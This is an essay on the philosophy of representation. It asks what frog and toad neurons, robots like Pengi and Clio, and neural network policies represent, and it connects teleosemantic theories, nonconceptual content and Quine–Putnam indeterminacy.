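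Some experimental evidence suggests that cells in the tectum, at least, do not represent the retinal pattern. A stripe 20 millimeters long at a distance of 10 centimeters casts an image of the same size as one 40 millimeters long at 20 centimeters. In freely moving toads, retinal cells respond to the size of the image, whereas tectal cells respond to the actual size of the object. But the toad may judge distance from how the image shifts as the toad moves, so someone who thinks the cells represent a retinal pattern could count the shift as part of that pattern.

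### Choosing by biological function

Proponents of teleological theories of content try to choose between the candidates by appeal to biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually take a mechanism's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. Because a mechanism can fail to perform its function, these theories allow for mistaken representations.

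Ruth Millikan bases content on what the *consumer* of a signal needs. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. A call is true in circumstances where the consumers' response helps them survive.

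In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that snaps and swallows. Snapping helps the frog survive when there is food in front of it, so on Millikan's theory the state means *frog food* and misrepresents the pellet. The theory therefore allows a content that nothing in the eye detects, since a frog can't see whether something is nutritious. *How Frogs See the World* argues that this content doesn't fit the best scientific explanations of the frog's behavior, and that the content should include being small, dark and moving, but not being food.

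Millikan's rule also seems to include too much. For a snap to succeed, the object must be nutritious, within reach, not poisonous and small enough to swallow. A theorist could put all of these conditions into the content or summarize them with a phrase like "catchable food". The frog's needs rule out *small dark moving thing* as a complete description, but they don't determine how finely to divide the conditions of success.

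Karen Neander instead holds that a state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, she applies this theory to Ewert's toads. Their T5.2 cells respond to things that move in a worm-like way, whether or not those things are nutritious. So on her theory the state means roughly *worm-like thing there*, and it does not misrepresent a cardboard stripe moving lengthwise.

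Neander's theory still allows the toad to be wrong. After Ewert's team damaged the pretectum, the cell fired at a stripe moving broadside, misrepresenting it as worm-like. If the state meant *food*, a healthy toad would also be wrong about a stripe moving lengthwise, even though its visual system was working normally. Neander's content therefore fits better into an explanation of how the toad sees.

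But the answer depends on what "respond to" means. If it means that a property has to cause the firing, the cells represent *worm-like thing*. One could also say that the cells have the function of firing when prey is present, since that correlation is presumably why selection favored them. The cells would then represent both *worm-like thing* and *prey*, so they would represent the cardboard stripe correctly as worm-like but incorrectly as prey. Light and retinal images also cause the firing, so the causal version needs a reason to say that the cells represent the object rather than the light or the retinal image. Neander acknowledges this as a general challenge.

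Neander's approach takes its inventory from neuroscience, but neuroscientists also have to choose their variables. Ewert varied the lengths of his stimuli along and across their direction of movement because these lengths are easy to measure and compare. He recognized that toads also use other cues, including color, and can learn to distinguish striped from dotted shapes. "Worm-like" summarizes the responses to the stimuli the experimenters tried, so someone who tried other stimuli might write a different summary.

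Fred Dretske, who raised the puzzle about magnetic bacteria, combines information with learning. Suppose an internal state regularly carries information about some condition and, through learning, comes to control an animal's behavior because it carries that information. The state then acquires the function of indicating the condition, and it is in error whenever it occurs without that condition.

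Ewert's toads provide another test of this idea. After experimenters repeatedly fed them mealworms by hand, the toads began to hunt large moving objects, including the hand. If a trained toad then lunges at an empty hand, it is wrong if the state means *food* but right if the state means *large moving thing*. During training, the same signal carried information about both. An experimenter could separate hands from other large objects by moving the other objects past the toad without food. Separating the hand from the food would be harder, because food drives the learning.

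In 1988 Dretske also suggested that a state represents whatever condition is most probable when the state occurs. Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, credits Neander with a decisive objection. The toad can tell roughly where a worm-like thing is, but the thing is always at least as likely to be somewhere in a large area as in a particular small part of it. Dretske's suggestion therefore favors vaguer content than the toad's abilities justify.

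One response is to accept that the content is indeterminate, as Bergman does for some representations. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers this response for neurons that might represent *prey*, *flying insect*, *small target* or *black dot*, and resists it. If these neurons have no determinate content, then many unconscious states in the human brain probably have none either, which seems to conflict with the best theories in cognitive science. This is a real objection, though those theories may not need contents as fine-grained as the ones philosophers argue about.

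### Success, and training in place of evolution

In his theory, Nicholas Shea starts with a task that a system performs reliably because evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilized its performance. He then asks which correlation between the system's internal states and the world explains its success.

The frog's state correlates with small dark moving things and with food. The correlation with food directly explains how the frog feeds itself, while the correlation with small dark moving things helps to explain it only because such things are usually edible near ponds. According to Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Shea's theory gives the state the content *nutritious flying object*, so the frog is mistaken when it responds to the pellet.

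This seems right if the task is to get food. If the task is to hit small moving targets, the correlation with such targets explains the success directly, and a frog that hits a pellet has made no mistake. Frogs do both reliably, and hitting targets is part of how they get food. So on Shea's theory, what the cells represent depends largely on which task we choose. Evidence about which outcomes kept the behavior going can at least support that choice.

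Shea's theory is also easier to apply to artificial networks, which have no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren introduce the problem with Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. On a strictly evolutionary theory, none of Swampman's states mean anything, even though they are organized in the same way as the person's. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. Landau and Keren suggest that the states of a large language model could acquire content in a similar way. They also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a model's states represent apart from any particular task.

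If training does stand in for evolution, the frog's problem also arises for AI systems. Suppose that training rewards a network for matching the labels on photographs, and that some of the people who labeled them mistook pellets for flies. When one of these pellets triggers an internal state that helps produce the label "fly", that state is false if it means *fly* and true if it means *thing that people label as a fly*. The people who chose the labels fixed an inventory before training began, but the network's success at matching the labels doesn't show that its states have the same contents as the labels.

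Engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can often inspect the training data and train a new network on a changed version. For example, they could add many correctly labeled photographs of pellets and see whether the state stops responding to pellets. This could help to distinguish *fly* from *small dark thing*, even if it could not distinguish *fly* from *thing that people correctly label as a fly*.

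### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks the search for a single correct content is "something of a fool's errand". She divides an explanation of vision into a theory and a gloss. The theory describes the physical states, the mathematical function they compute, and facts about the environment that explain why computing this function helps the animal. The gloss informally describes the states as representing flies or edges, which makes it easier to see how the theory answers the question that prompted it.

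The mathematical part of the theory has its own standard of error. Suppose a device adds numbers, and a mapping assigns a number to each of its physical states. If the device goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then into the state for 99, it has made a mistake. We can identify this mistake without knowing how the device evolved.

Egan lets the choice of everyday content depend on what the theorist wants to explain. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes her 2025 book, and in a reply to a reader there she applies the book's view to the frog. A theorist can choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain how the process helps it survive, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. The frog's response to the pellet is then a mistake if the content is *fly* or *food*, but not if it is *small dark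 moving thing*.

In her 2014 paper, Egan imagines how the audience might affect the choice. A visual mechanism on Earth responds to the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows and helps its owner see just as well. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. In Egan's story the textbook sells badly on Earth. Its longer inventory is no less scientific, but it is less useful to readers there, who want to know how animals find edges.

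So Egan does not object to fixing an inventory beforehand, as long as nobody mistakes it for a discovery about the frog. This resembles Smith's advice to declare one's assumptions. But Egan thinks some glosses are better than others for some purposes. She agrees with Neander that *worm-like* is a much better description of what T5.2 cells respond to than *prey* or *food*. She denies only that evolutionary function helps explain this, since researchers had to map the cells' responses before they could say what selection had favored the cells for. By then, she argues, they had already explained how the toad recognizes prey.

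Neander replies that some of these questions don't compete. An ecologist can call an insect the toad's prey without supposing that the toad represents it as prey, because only the ecologist needs the concept. But when a theorist explains the toad's vision, it matters which contents the theorist attributes. Even if two methods explained vision equally well and supported different contents, Neander thinks one could conclude that the state really has both, each relative to a method.

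She also objects that a researcher's aims are themselves about something, so a theory that explains content by such aims leaves their content unexplained. Egan responds that she is describing how cognitive scientists attribute content, not offering a theory of what content ultimately is. This answers the objection but leaves open how a scientist's own thoughts get their contents.

Orlandi argues that uncertainty about what the toad's neurons represent doesn't show that their content depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, and what it measures depends on the system it is part of. This is a good reason not to conclude that a mechanism has no real meaning in one system just because it could have meant something else. The example is less helpful for choosing between *food* and *worm-like thing*, because both are candidates for what the same neurons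 represent in the same toad.

Egan's position also requires that researchers can identify the vehicle without the gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt this. Like researchers who probe networks, neuroscientists choose a variable before they look for its vehicle. They may then revise their view of which cells matter, or of whether the rate or the timing of their firing carries the information. Mace and Roskies conclude that content attributions are part of the theory itself. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) also argues against Egan that content has an explanatory role in some areas of neuroscience.

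The history of the frog and toad experiments gives this objection some support. Lettvin and colleagues found their "bug perceivers" in the optic nerve. Researchers later looked for cells that distinguish prey from other things, found none in the retina, and moved the search to the tectum. The T5.2 cells became the main candidate for the vehicle because their activity matched the toad's choice of prey. Egan can reply that a question about prey may guide a search without appearing in the final explanation, which needs only the cells' causes and effects. But someone searching for cells that detect sudden darkness would have stopped at the dimming detectors in the retina and had a different vehicle to explain.

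## Robots that act without a list of objects

Engineers build a robot's internal states, so they don't have to search for them as neuroscientists do in a toad's brain, but they still have to decide what the states represent. In the 1980s, AI researchers usually decided this in advance by naming every object around the machine and storing facts under each name. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game without any explicit model of its world.

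### A bee without a name

In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a screen full of ice cubes while bees pursue it. The penguin and the bees can kill each other by kicking ice cubes, and a bee can also kill the penguin by stinging it. Pengi is a program that plays Pengo.

A conventional program would name each bee and ice cube and store facts about them. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes from Hampshire College, gives the example (next-to block-213 bee-23). The program would update these facts as things moved and use them to work out a plan. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) calls this *objective* representation, because each name applies to the same thing whatever the player is doing.

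Pengi instead uses *deictic* representation, which picks things out by their relation to the player and the player's current activity. One of its states concerns *the-bee-I-am-attacking*, and another concerns whether *the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me*. These phrases are labels for readers, and the program contains nothing like them. Agre hyphenates them because the states have no parts that correspond to the separate words.

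Pengi connects such a state to a particular bee by putting a visual marker on it, which follows the bee around the screen. Simple visual operations check whether the marked bee lines up with an ice cube and whether anything is in the way. The results go to a network of logic gates with no memory, which turns them into a joystick position and a button press. If a cube is lined up with the bee, the gates send the penguin behind the cube to kick it. The process runs again a moment later with fresh results, so if the bee has flown off, the gates produce a different move.

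Pengi's best maneuver is to kick one ice cube into another so that the moving cube stops in line with a bee, then go behind that cube and kick it at the bee. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube is now lined up with a bee, whereas a planning program would make it because it was the next step in the plan. Pengi would make the same kick if the cube had been there all along.

### Adding the names back

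Suppose Pengi attacks BEE-34 and then BEE-35. A program that gives each bee its own name has to represent these as two different situations. To apply the same tactic to both, it needs a general rule with a variable, such as "for any bee x, if I am attacking x, then…". Pengi is in the same state both times, so the same circuit handles both without a variable.

Reading names into Pengi's states also changes which states count as mistaken. Suppose two bees cross paths, and Pengi's marker slips from BEE-34 to BEE-35. BEE-35 is flying away from the penguin, while BEE-34 has turned back toward it. The state is now false if it means "BEE-34 is running away from me", but true if it means "the bee I am attacking is running away from me", because Pengi is now attacking BEE-35. The penguin plays on as before and may well kill BEE-35. Pengi's behavior doesn't support the reading with names, because nothing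 the program does depends on which bee is which.

Agre considers the objection that ordinary logic could express the same thing with an added symbol for "I". He replies that expressing a relation to a bee is easy, and that the hard part is staying in contact with the bee as it moves. This describes how Pengi works well, but a theorist can still use a list of bees to state the truth conditions. The theorist can treat *the-bee-I-am-attacking* as a function that takes each moment of the game and returns a bee, much like Guarino's functions from arrangements of blocks to lists of pairs. BEE-34 and BEE-35 are then in the theorist's inventory, though not in Pengi's.

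Doing without names also limits the program. Pengi can't tell apart several bees with the same role, or remember that one of them is especially dangerous. Agre answers that people also find it nearly impossible to follow an arbitrary monster through a video game, and that they usually mark an important object or put it in a special place. But he also describes a mistake of his own. At an outdoor café, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down. When he picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper started to blow away. He had treated the mug as *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from* without connecting it to the paperweight. A single record for the mug, listing both uses, might have prevented this.

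The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg doubted that this approach could handle harder problems, because a machine that stores a response to every possible situation may need an enormous amount of circuitry. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a related program that stacks lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a challenge Ginsberg had proposed. Visual markers let a program like this reuse the same circuits for different blocks. So lacking names limits a machine less than it seems, at least when the machine can look at the things it needs to tell apart.

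Pengi still has an inventory, but of roles and kinds of things rather than individuals. Agre acknowledges that its designers chose it: "In building Pengi we made the choices ourselves." He also points out that the same choices come up elsewhere. Deictic representation doesn't settle whether a robot should represent the cup it is drinking from, the container it is drinking from, or the china teacup it is drinking from, so a designer has to decide.

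### Content specified by ability

Agre mainly wanted to show that an agent can manage with simpler machinery. The philosopher Adrian Cussins also avoided ready-made objects, but he did so to explain how a creature comes to think about objects at all. In *The connectionist construction of concepts* (1990), Cussins argues that classical cognitive science took its theory of representation from logic, and so could explain mental life only through relations that involve concepts.

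Cussins uses the term *task domain* for a part of the world that someone has already divided into objects, properties and relations. The blocks on the table, written as ⟨D, R⟩, are a task domain. A theorist who says that a robot's state means "block a is on block b" specifies the state's content by reference to this domain. This approach may be fine for a creature that already thinks of blocks as separate, lasting things. But it can't explain how the creature learned to think that way, because the theorist credits the creature with the division from the start.

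Cussins's alternative is to specify some contents by what a creature can do. A policeman once stopped him on his motorcycle and asked if he knew how fast he had been going. In one sense he did, because he had been adjusting his riding to his speed, but he didn't know it as a number of miles per hour. The number describes his speed but not how it appeared to him as he rode. Describing that would require describing his ability to brake, lean and steer through gaps at that speed.

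A theorist can mention roads and brakes while describing this ability, because Cussins only denies that the rider has to think of the world in those terms. This makes his position easier to defend than Smith's account of registration, in which the theorist can't take any object for granted. But an ability can be described in more than one way. A frog's ability to catch flies is also an ability to hit small dark moving things, so a theorist who explains the frog's content by its abilities still has to decide which ability to cite.

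Cussins's view is one version of the theory of *nonconceptual content*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), this theory holds that a creature can represent the world without possessing the concepts needed to specify what it represents. Beliefs usually seem to require those concepts. If someone believes that her car is in the driveway, a physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but this would describe her belief badly because it leaves out how she thinks about the car. Many philosophers therefore hold that one should specify a belief using only concepts the believer has. Proponents of nonconceptual content lift this restriction, most often for perception.

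Lifting the restriction could mean either of two things for an inventory. On the *state view*, perception and belief may have the same kind of content, but a creature can perceive without having the relevant concepts. A theorist can then use an ordinary list of objects to say what an infant or a robot represents. On the *content view*, perception has a different kind of content, which a list of objects may misdescribe. Toribio, the critic of Smith, argues that the first view leads to the second, because a description of content has to be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, and a description that uses concepts the creature lacks isn't faithful. The argument is good if this requirement holds, but it's less clear that the requirement makes sense for Pengi, which may not apprehend its world at all.

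A theory that removes objects from its account of content may remove too much. Hutto, in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, sees a dilemma for Cussins. If nonconceptual content is to explain where thoughts about objects come from, a theorist can't define it in terms of truth and reference to objects. But without truth and reference, it's hard to say when the content is correct, and a state that can't be correct or incorrect doesn't seem to have content.

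Hutto responds by allowing correctness conditions that aren't truth conditions and basing them on biological function, as Millikan does. A honeybee's dance, for example, has the function of sending other bees to nectar. The dance is faulty if it sends them to the wrong place, even if no bee has a thought about nectar. This provides a standard of error without crediting the bees with concepts, but the theorist still has to choose between *nectar*, *food* and perhaps *place worth visiting*, as with the frog.

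### Using a robot in place of a sentence

If content of this kind exists, people need a way to say what it is. The philosopher Ron Chrisley argues in *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) that the usual method, using a clause beginning with "that", doesn't work.

Hutto reports Chrisley's suggestion that a young infant may be able to represent a glass in front of it and its mother behind it, but not a glass behind it. The infant can hear its mother when she is out of sight, but it can't yet think of a glass as existing unseen. An adult who can think that there is a glass in front of her can also think that there is one behind her, because she can combine the idea of a glass with any position she knows about. The philosopher Gareth Evans called the requirement that thinkers be able to recombine ideas in this way the *generality constraint*. It is therefore misleading to say "The infant thinks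 that there is a glass in front of it", because this suggests an ability to recombine ideas that the infant lacks.

In 1995 Chrisley proposed other ways to specify content. One can list the perceptual and bodily abilities that constitute having the content, or build or demonstrate a system that has them. One can also point to something in oneself or one's surroundings that goes along with having the content, much as a person might explain a taste by offering a bite.

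Chrisley later applied these ideas to a real robot. In *The SEER Project*, Chrisley and Morse object that traditional robotics needs symbolic representations designed in advance. The Computer Arts Society's *Experience Through The Eye Of The Robot* (2012) describes the related SEER-3 project, in which Chrisley and Joel Parthemore used an off-the-shelf Sony robotic dog to look for new ways to specify the nonconceptual content of experience.

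The robot's program outputs a picture assembled from what the robot expects its camera would register if its head turned in various directions, rather than simply the current camera image. The project drew on the theory that seeing something partly consists in expecting how one's sensations would change if one moved. The picture changes as the robot moves and its expectations change.

Such a picture can specify which colors and brightnesses the robot expects in which directions, in more detail than a sentence could. It doesn't specify which patches belong to one object, whether a surface continues behind another, or what kind of thing anything is. A person who sees a chair in the picture has grouped the patches into an object and classified it themselves.

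The picture also doesn't show that the robot experiences anything. Chrisley and Parthemore wanted to specify the experience of a hypothetical organism that the robot models, which didn't require the robot itself to be conscious. Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, cites their remark that having an image of a thing is not the same as experiencing it.

The method reduces what the describer has to assume, but someone still has to choose a rule for turning the robot's states into colored patches, and that rule has its own short inventory of directions and colors. A different rule could produce a picture of expected distances, or of where the robot could walk. The method seems most useful for comparing two states of the same robot under the same rule.

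### Bodies without concepts

The philosopher Tyler Burge agrees that perception doesn't need concepts, but he thinks it still represents physical bodies. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he argues, against a long tradition, that a creature can represent an object without any general understanding of what objects are, such as that they can exist unseen. He thinks it is enough for the creature's perceptual system to separate the properties of things from the changing ways they stimulate the senses. The toad's tectal cells do this when they respond to an object's actual size. Burge regards such *constancies* as a mark of real perception.

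On this view, Cussins's task domain is less of a problem. A theorist can say that an infant sees a body in front of it without crediting the infant with the concept of a body or replacing the word "body" with a description of abilities. The infant's visual system itself divides the scene into bodies, so the theorist isn't imposing that division.

Experiments can partly answer whether infants do this. In 1983 the psychologists Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid the rod's middle. Infants look less at a display as they get used to it, and the experimenters repeated this one until looking time had fallen to about half. Then they removed the block and showed each infant two displays in turn: a complete rod, and two short rods moving together with a gap where the block had been.

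The infants looked longer at the two short rods. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so this suggests they had been seeing one connected rod behind the block. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, infants looked about equally at the two displays, so it is unlikely that they just find gaps interesting.

The experiment also rules out the possibility that the infants represented only *two ends moving together*. The two short rods moved together too, so if that were all the infants represented, the short rods should have surprised them no more than the complete rod. The infants' state has to involve connection in some way. *One body* is a natural description of it, though *one continuous surface* would explain the result equally well.

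In a 1996 experiment, Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested how infants count objects. A toy came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it, then a different kind of toy did the same on the other side. The screen then dropped to reveal either one toy or two. Ten-month-olds did not seem surprised to find only one, but they looked longer when one was missing if they had briefly seen both toys together beforehand. Twelve-month-olds looked longer even without first seeing the toys together.

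At ten months, infants seem to count things by where they are and how they move, not by whether one is a truck and the other a duck. This fits evidence Raftopoulos and Müller cite in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience* that people form representations of objects from location, movement and visible features before any conceptual information comes in. The infants' behavior also counts against Chrisley's example of an infant, or at least limits it to younger infants, since keeping track of two toys behind a screen requires some grasp of things one can't see.

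But the results don't show that this way of dividing the world is built in. In later studies, newborns looked longer at the complete rod, the opposite of what four-month-olds do. Two-month-olds behaved like four-month-olds if the block was narrow enough. Cussins could say that the infants were still acquiring the abilities from which thoughts about objects develop. Both experiments also used displays that the experimenters had already divided into rods, toys and screens. They tested whether infants divide things as adults do, and would probably not detect a division that no adult had thought of.

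It's also risky to infer that a system represents an object just because it interacts with the object successfully. Barkasi and Openshaw argue in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent* that people can perceive and interact with an object even when their sensory systems have not constructed a representation of it. One of their cases is looking at a group of nearby things. If they are right about people, a robot that picks up a cup doesn't show by doing so that it represents the cup.

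### One pile, or two objects

The right units for a robot depend on its task and are not always whole bodies. Maggio, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give the example of a piano. A robot moving the piano across a room can treat it as one object, but a robot playing it must find the keys, and one tuning it also needs the strings and tuning pins. Older mapping systems looked for a fixed list of tens or hundreds of kinds of things. Newer ones can handle almost any word, but their users have to tune a threshold for when two pieces of a scene belong together. Clio, a mapping system, groups the pieces according to the robot's task.

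The user gives Clio a list of tasks in ordinary language. As the robot moves around, a segmentation network divides the camera images into many small segments without naming them, and Clio combines these into three-dimensional pieces. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each piece with each task, and marks pieces that don't match any task well enough as irrelevant. It then merges neighboring pieces as long as this loses little information about which tasks they matter for.

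Clio's rule for merging comes from a method called the *information bottleneck*. Let X be the original pieces, Y the tasks and X̃ the groups that result from merging. The aim is to choose the groups that minimize

I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y)

where I is mutual information. The first term is smaller when the groups keep less detail about the individual pieces, and the second term rewards groups that are informative about the tasks. A larger β puts more weight on the tasks. Clio approximates the solution by repeatedly making the merger that loses the least information about Y, and it stops when the next merger would lose more than a set fraction of the total.

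In a simplified scene, the same things can be counted as different numbers of objects. Suppose a desk holds a pile of two hot sauce packets and one mustard packet, with a notebook some distance away. Each item is a single piece, all four have equal weight, and each matters for exactly one task.

If the tasks are "get condiment packets" and "get notebooks", all three packets matter for the same task. Merging them loses nothing, so the pile becomes one object.

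If the tasks are "get hot sauce packets", "get mustard packets" and "get notebooks", the pieces carry 1.5 bits of information about the tasks. Merging the two hot sauce packets still loses nothing. But adding the mustard would make the group two-thirds hot sauce and one-third mustard, leaving 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each piece's task. The group contains three-quarters of all the pieces, so the merger would lose 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, or 46% of the total. Unless the threshold is very high, Clio stops before this merger, and the same pile becomes two objects.

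Maggio and colleagues did something similar with a real office cubicle. When the task list included "get condiments packets", Clio grouped a pile of different packets into one object. When the list instead had separate tasks for hot sauce and Grey Poupon mustard, Clio divided the pile by type of sauce. Fourteen other tasks were the same in both runs.

They also tested how well Clio finds the objects that people consider right for each task. The table compares the small pieces with the objects that one version of Clio made by merging them. The F1 score combines the share of the right objects that the system found with the share of its detections that were right. A perfect score is 1.

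| Scene | Right objects, according to people | Pieces before merging | Objects after merging | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicle | 18 | 1,070 | 48 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Office | 33 | 1,883 | 84 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Apartment | 28 | 1,694 | 90 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Most of the gain comes from fewer wrong detections. In the office, Clio found 64% of the right objects, while the unmerged pieces included 70%, probably because things like staplers already tend to show up as single pieces.

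Building an ordinary map first and then deleting whatever is irrelevant to the tasks can provide some of this benefit. Maggio and colleagues tried this with two other mapping systems. It reduced wrong detections, but it couldn't determine whether a stack of notebooks should be one object or several, and it never found more of the right objects than the unfiltered maps did. In the cubicle, the better of these filtered maps had an F1 score of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for Clio.

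In seven trials with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the researchers asked for 21 objects, including a snorkel and a rope toy for dogs. Clio selected the wrong object from its map only once. Spot picked up the right object in just over half the attempts, and most failures came from its grasping or navigation.

Clio can also use words to group places into rooms, but they don't always help. The researchers compared it with Hydra, which finds rooms from geometry alone. Clio did better in the office, with an average F1 score of 0.76 against 0.70, because areas like a kitchenette may have no walls around them. In the apartment, where most rooms are clearly separate spaces, Hydra scored 0.90 and Clio 0.69. So a division that ignores words and tasks can be better where physical boundaries are clear, roughly as one would expect from Burge's view.

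Clio still depends on an inventory of objects. The user supplies part of it in the list of tasks, and CLIP supplies the connection between a word like "condiment" and what condiments look like, which it learned from images with captions. Clio can also merge pieces but not split them, so if the segmentation network treats a whole piano as one piece, no list of tasks will make Clio find the keys. The scores in the table depend on the judgment of people, who picked tasks for which the right objects were fairly obvious. They show that Clio can match people's divisions when it is given the task, which is useful, but they aren't evidence that it found divisions that exist independently of people.

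Later work leaves more of the choice to software. *ASHiTA* (2025), by Yun Chang and colleagues, uses a language model to break a general instruction into smaller tasks that fit the scene, and builds the map around those tasks. The language model therefore writes the detailed list instead of the user, but the list is still in the user's language.

### When there is no map to read

Many recent robots have no map of objects. Their control programs, or *policies*, are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One example is OpenVLA, released in 2024. Engineers can't read a list of objects from OpenVLA, as they can from Clio.

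Researchers can still look for representations of objects inside a robot policy that has no list of objects. In 2025 Hong Lu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of one such policy, OpenVLA, while it did simulated tasks with a robot arm. The probes identified relations between objects, such as one being on top of another, with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. But the researchers had written the list of relations beforehand, and a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses these relations to choose its movements. Researchers could test this by altering the activations that correspond to "the bowl is on the plate" and seeing whether the arm reaches somewhere else.

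Some policies learn about objects from labels in their training data. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 policy π0.5 partly on images labeled with the locations of particular objects. Before producing movements, the policy produces a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate. It doesn't keep a list of everything in the room, but people's names for things helped shape its training, and it uses such names as it works.

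The claims an engineer can reasonably make about any of these machines depend on what would make those claims wrong. Suppose someone takes the mustard off the desk after Clio has made its map. If the tasks treated the packets as one pile, the map's entry for "condiment packets" is still correct, because the hot sauce is still there. If mustard had its own task, the map has an entry for mustard that is now false. The engineer therefore needs to cite the list of tasks to say whether the map is wrong.

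A policy like OpenVLA has no list of objects that an engineer could cite as evidence of what it represents, so the engineer has to experiment. If the robot reaches for the mustard on request, the engineer can replace the mustard with a packet of the same color that contains something else. If the robot reaches for the new packet just as readily, it may only be distinguishing yellow packets from red ones, and the engineer does not know enough to say that it represents the mustard.

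## An untrained language model that fits any algorithm

An engineer can rule out some descriptions of what a robot represents by replacing the mustard with another yellow packet, but philosophers have constructed rival descriptions that no such test could rule out. AI researchers have recently proved a similar result about neural networks. If they can translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables in any way they like, then almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. In experiments, they have even found a perfect fit for language models with random weights, which can't perform the task.

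### Rabbits, blocks and permutations

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine described a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "rabbit part" also fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of one. Pointing can't show which translation is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at some of its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local word for "is the same as", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that everything the speakers do fits more than one translation.

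Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument in 1981, which the robot with its stack of three blocks can illustrate. As before, a sits on b, b on c, and c on the table. The robot now has a name for each block, a symbol P for "is on" and a symbol T for "touches the table". We can shift every name along by one block, so that the name for a refers to b, the name for b refers to c, and the name for c refers to a. We then make the same shift in the lists of blocks to which P and T apply.

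| Symbol | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | b |
| s₂ | b | c |
| s₃ | c | a |
| P | {(a, b), (b, c)} | {(b, c), (c, a)} |
| T | {c} | {a} |

The string P(s₁, s₂) is true under the usual interpretation because (a, b) is in P's list, and true under the permuted one because (b, c) is in the new list. P(s₃, s₁) is false under both. Although every name refers to a different object under the permuted interpretation, the two interpretations give the same truth value to all 12 simple sentences that this vocabulary allows, and therefore to every longer sentence that combines them with words like "not", "and" and "every".

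The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be the permutation that takes a to b, b to c and c to a. A pair (x, y) is in the old list exactly when (π(x), π(y)) is in the new one, so the changes to the names and to the predicates cancel each other out.

One arrangement of the blocks was enough to separate "on" from "above", but moving the blocks can't rule out Putnam's new relation, because his method defines it for every arrangement. Under his rule, b bears the new relation to c whenever a sits on b, and so on for the other pairs, so P(s₁, s₂) is true in exactly the same arrangements as before.

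One might answer that s₁ refers to a because a is the block that makes the robot's camera activate s₁. Putnam replied that this only adds more sentences to the theory, and that someone could permute the interpretation of "makes" as well. His reply isn't convincing because, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, a causal theory says that the causes themselves fix what a symbol refers to, whatever the theorist's words for them refer to. But the causes often leave several candidates for what the symbol refers to, as they did for the frog.

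### How little structure says

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. Newman replied that if we know only the structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are.

Suppose we know only that some relation links three objects the way "on" links the blocks, from the first to the second and from the second to the third, with no other links. If any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, there are 2⁹ = 512 two-place relations on three objects, because each of the nine possible pairs is either on the list or off it. Six of these have the required pattern, one for each order of the objects. The claim is therefore true of any three objects, such as the moon, a teacup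 and the Eiffel Tower.

The same problem affects claims that a network's internal states mirror something in the world. If any relation among the states and any relation among the things can be used to establish the mirroring, then the states mirror the things whenever there are enough of each.

Lewis's solution, which he developed in the 1980s, was that some properties and relations are more *natural* than others, in that they mark real similarities and appear in the laws of nature. The rest are more or less arbitrary groupings. On this view, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. P therefore means "is on" rather than the permuted relation, which is less natural because whether it holds between b and c depends on where a is. Naturalness also answers Newman's objection, since hardly any of the 512 relations among the moon, the teacup and the tower are natural.

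Lewis's solution is less useful when the candidates are about equally natural. *Food* and *small dark moving thing* are both reasonable ways to group what a frog eats, and it's hard to see how we could use physics to rank them.

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 by looking at how words combine. Suppose the speakers also have a word for "white", and they say "white gavagai" when a white rabbit runs past but not when a brown rabbit with a white foot does. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should say it for the brown rabbit too, because its foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of Quine can translate the other word as "part of a white animal", but that translation uses whole animals to specify when the word applies. How speakers apply predicates to things, and count those things as the same or different, is evidence about which things they are talking about.

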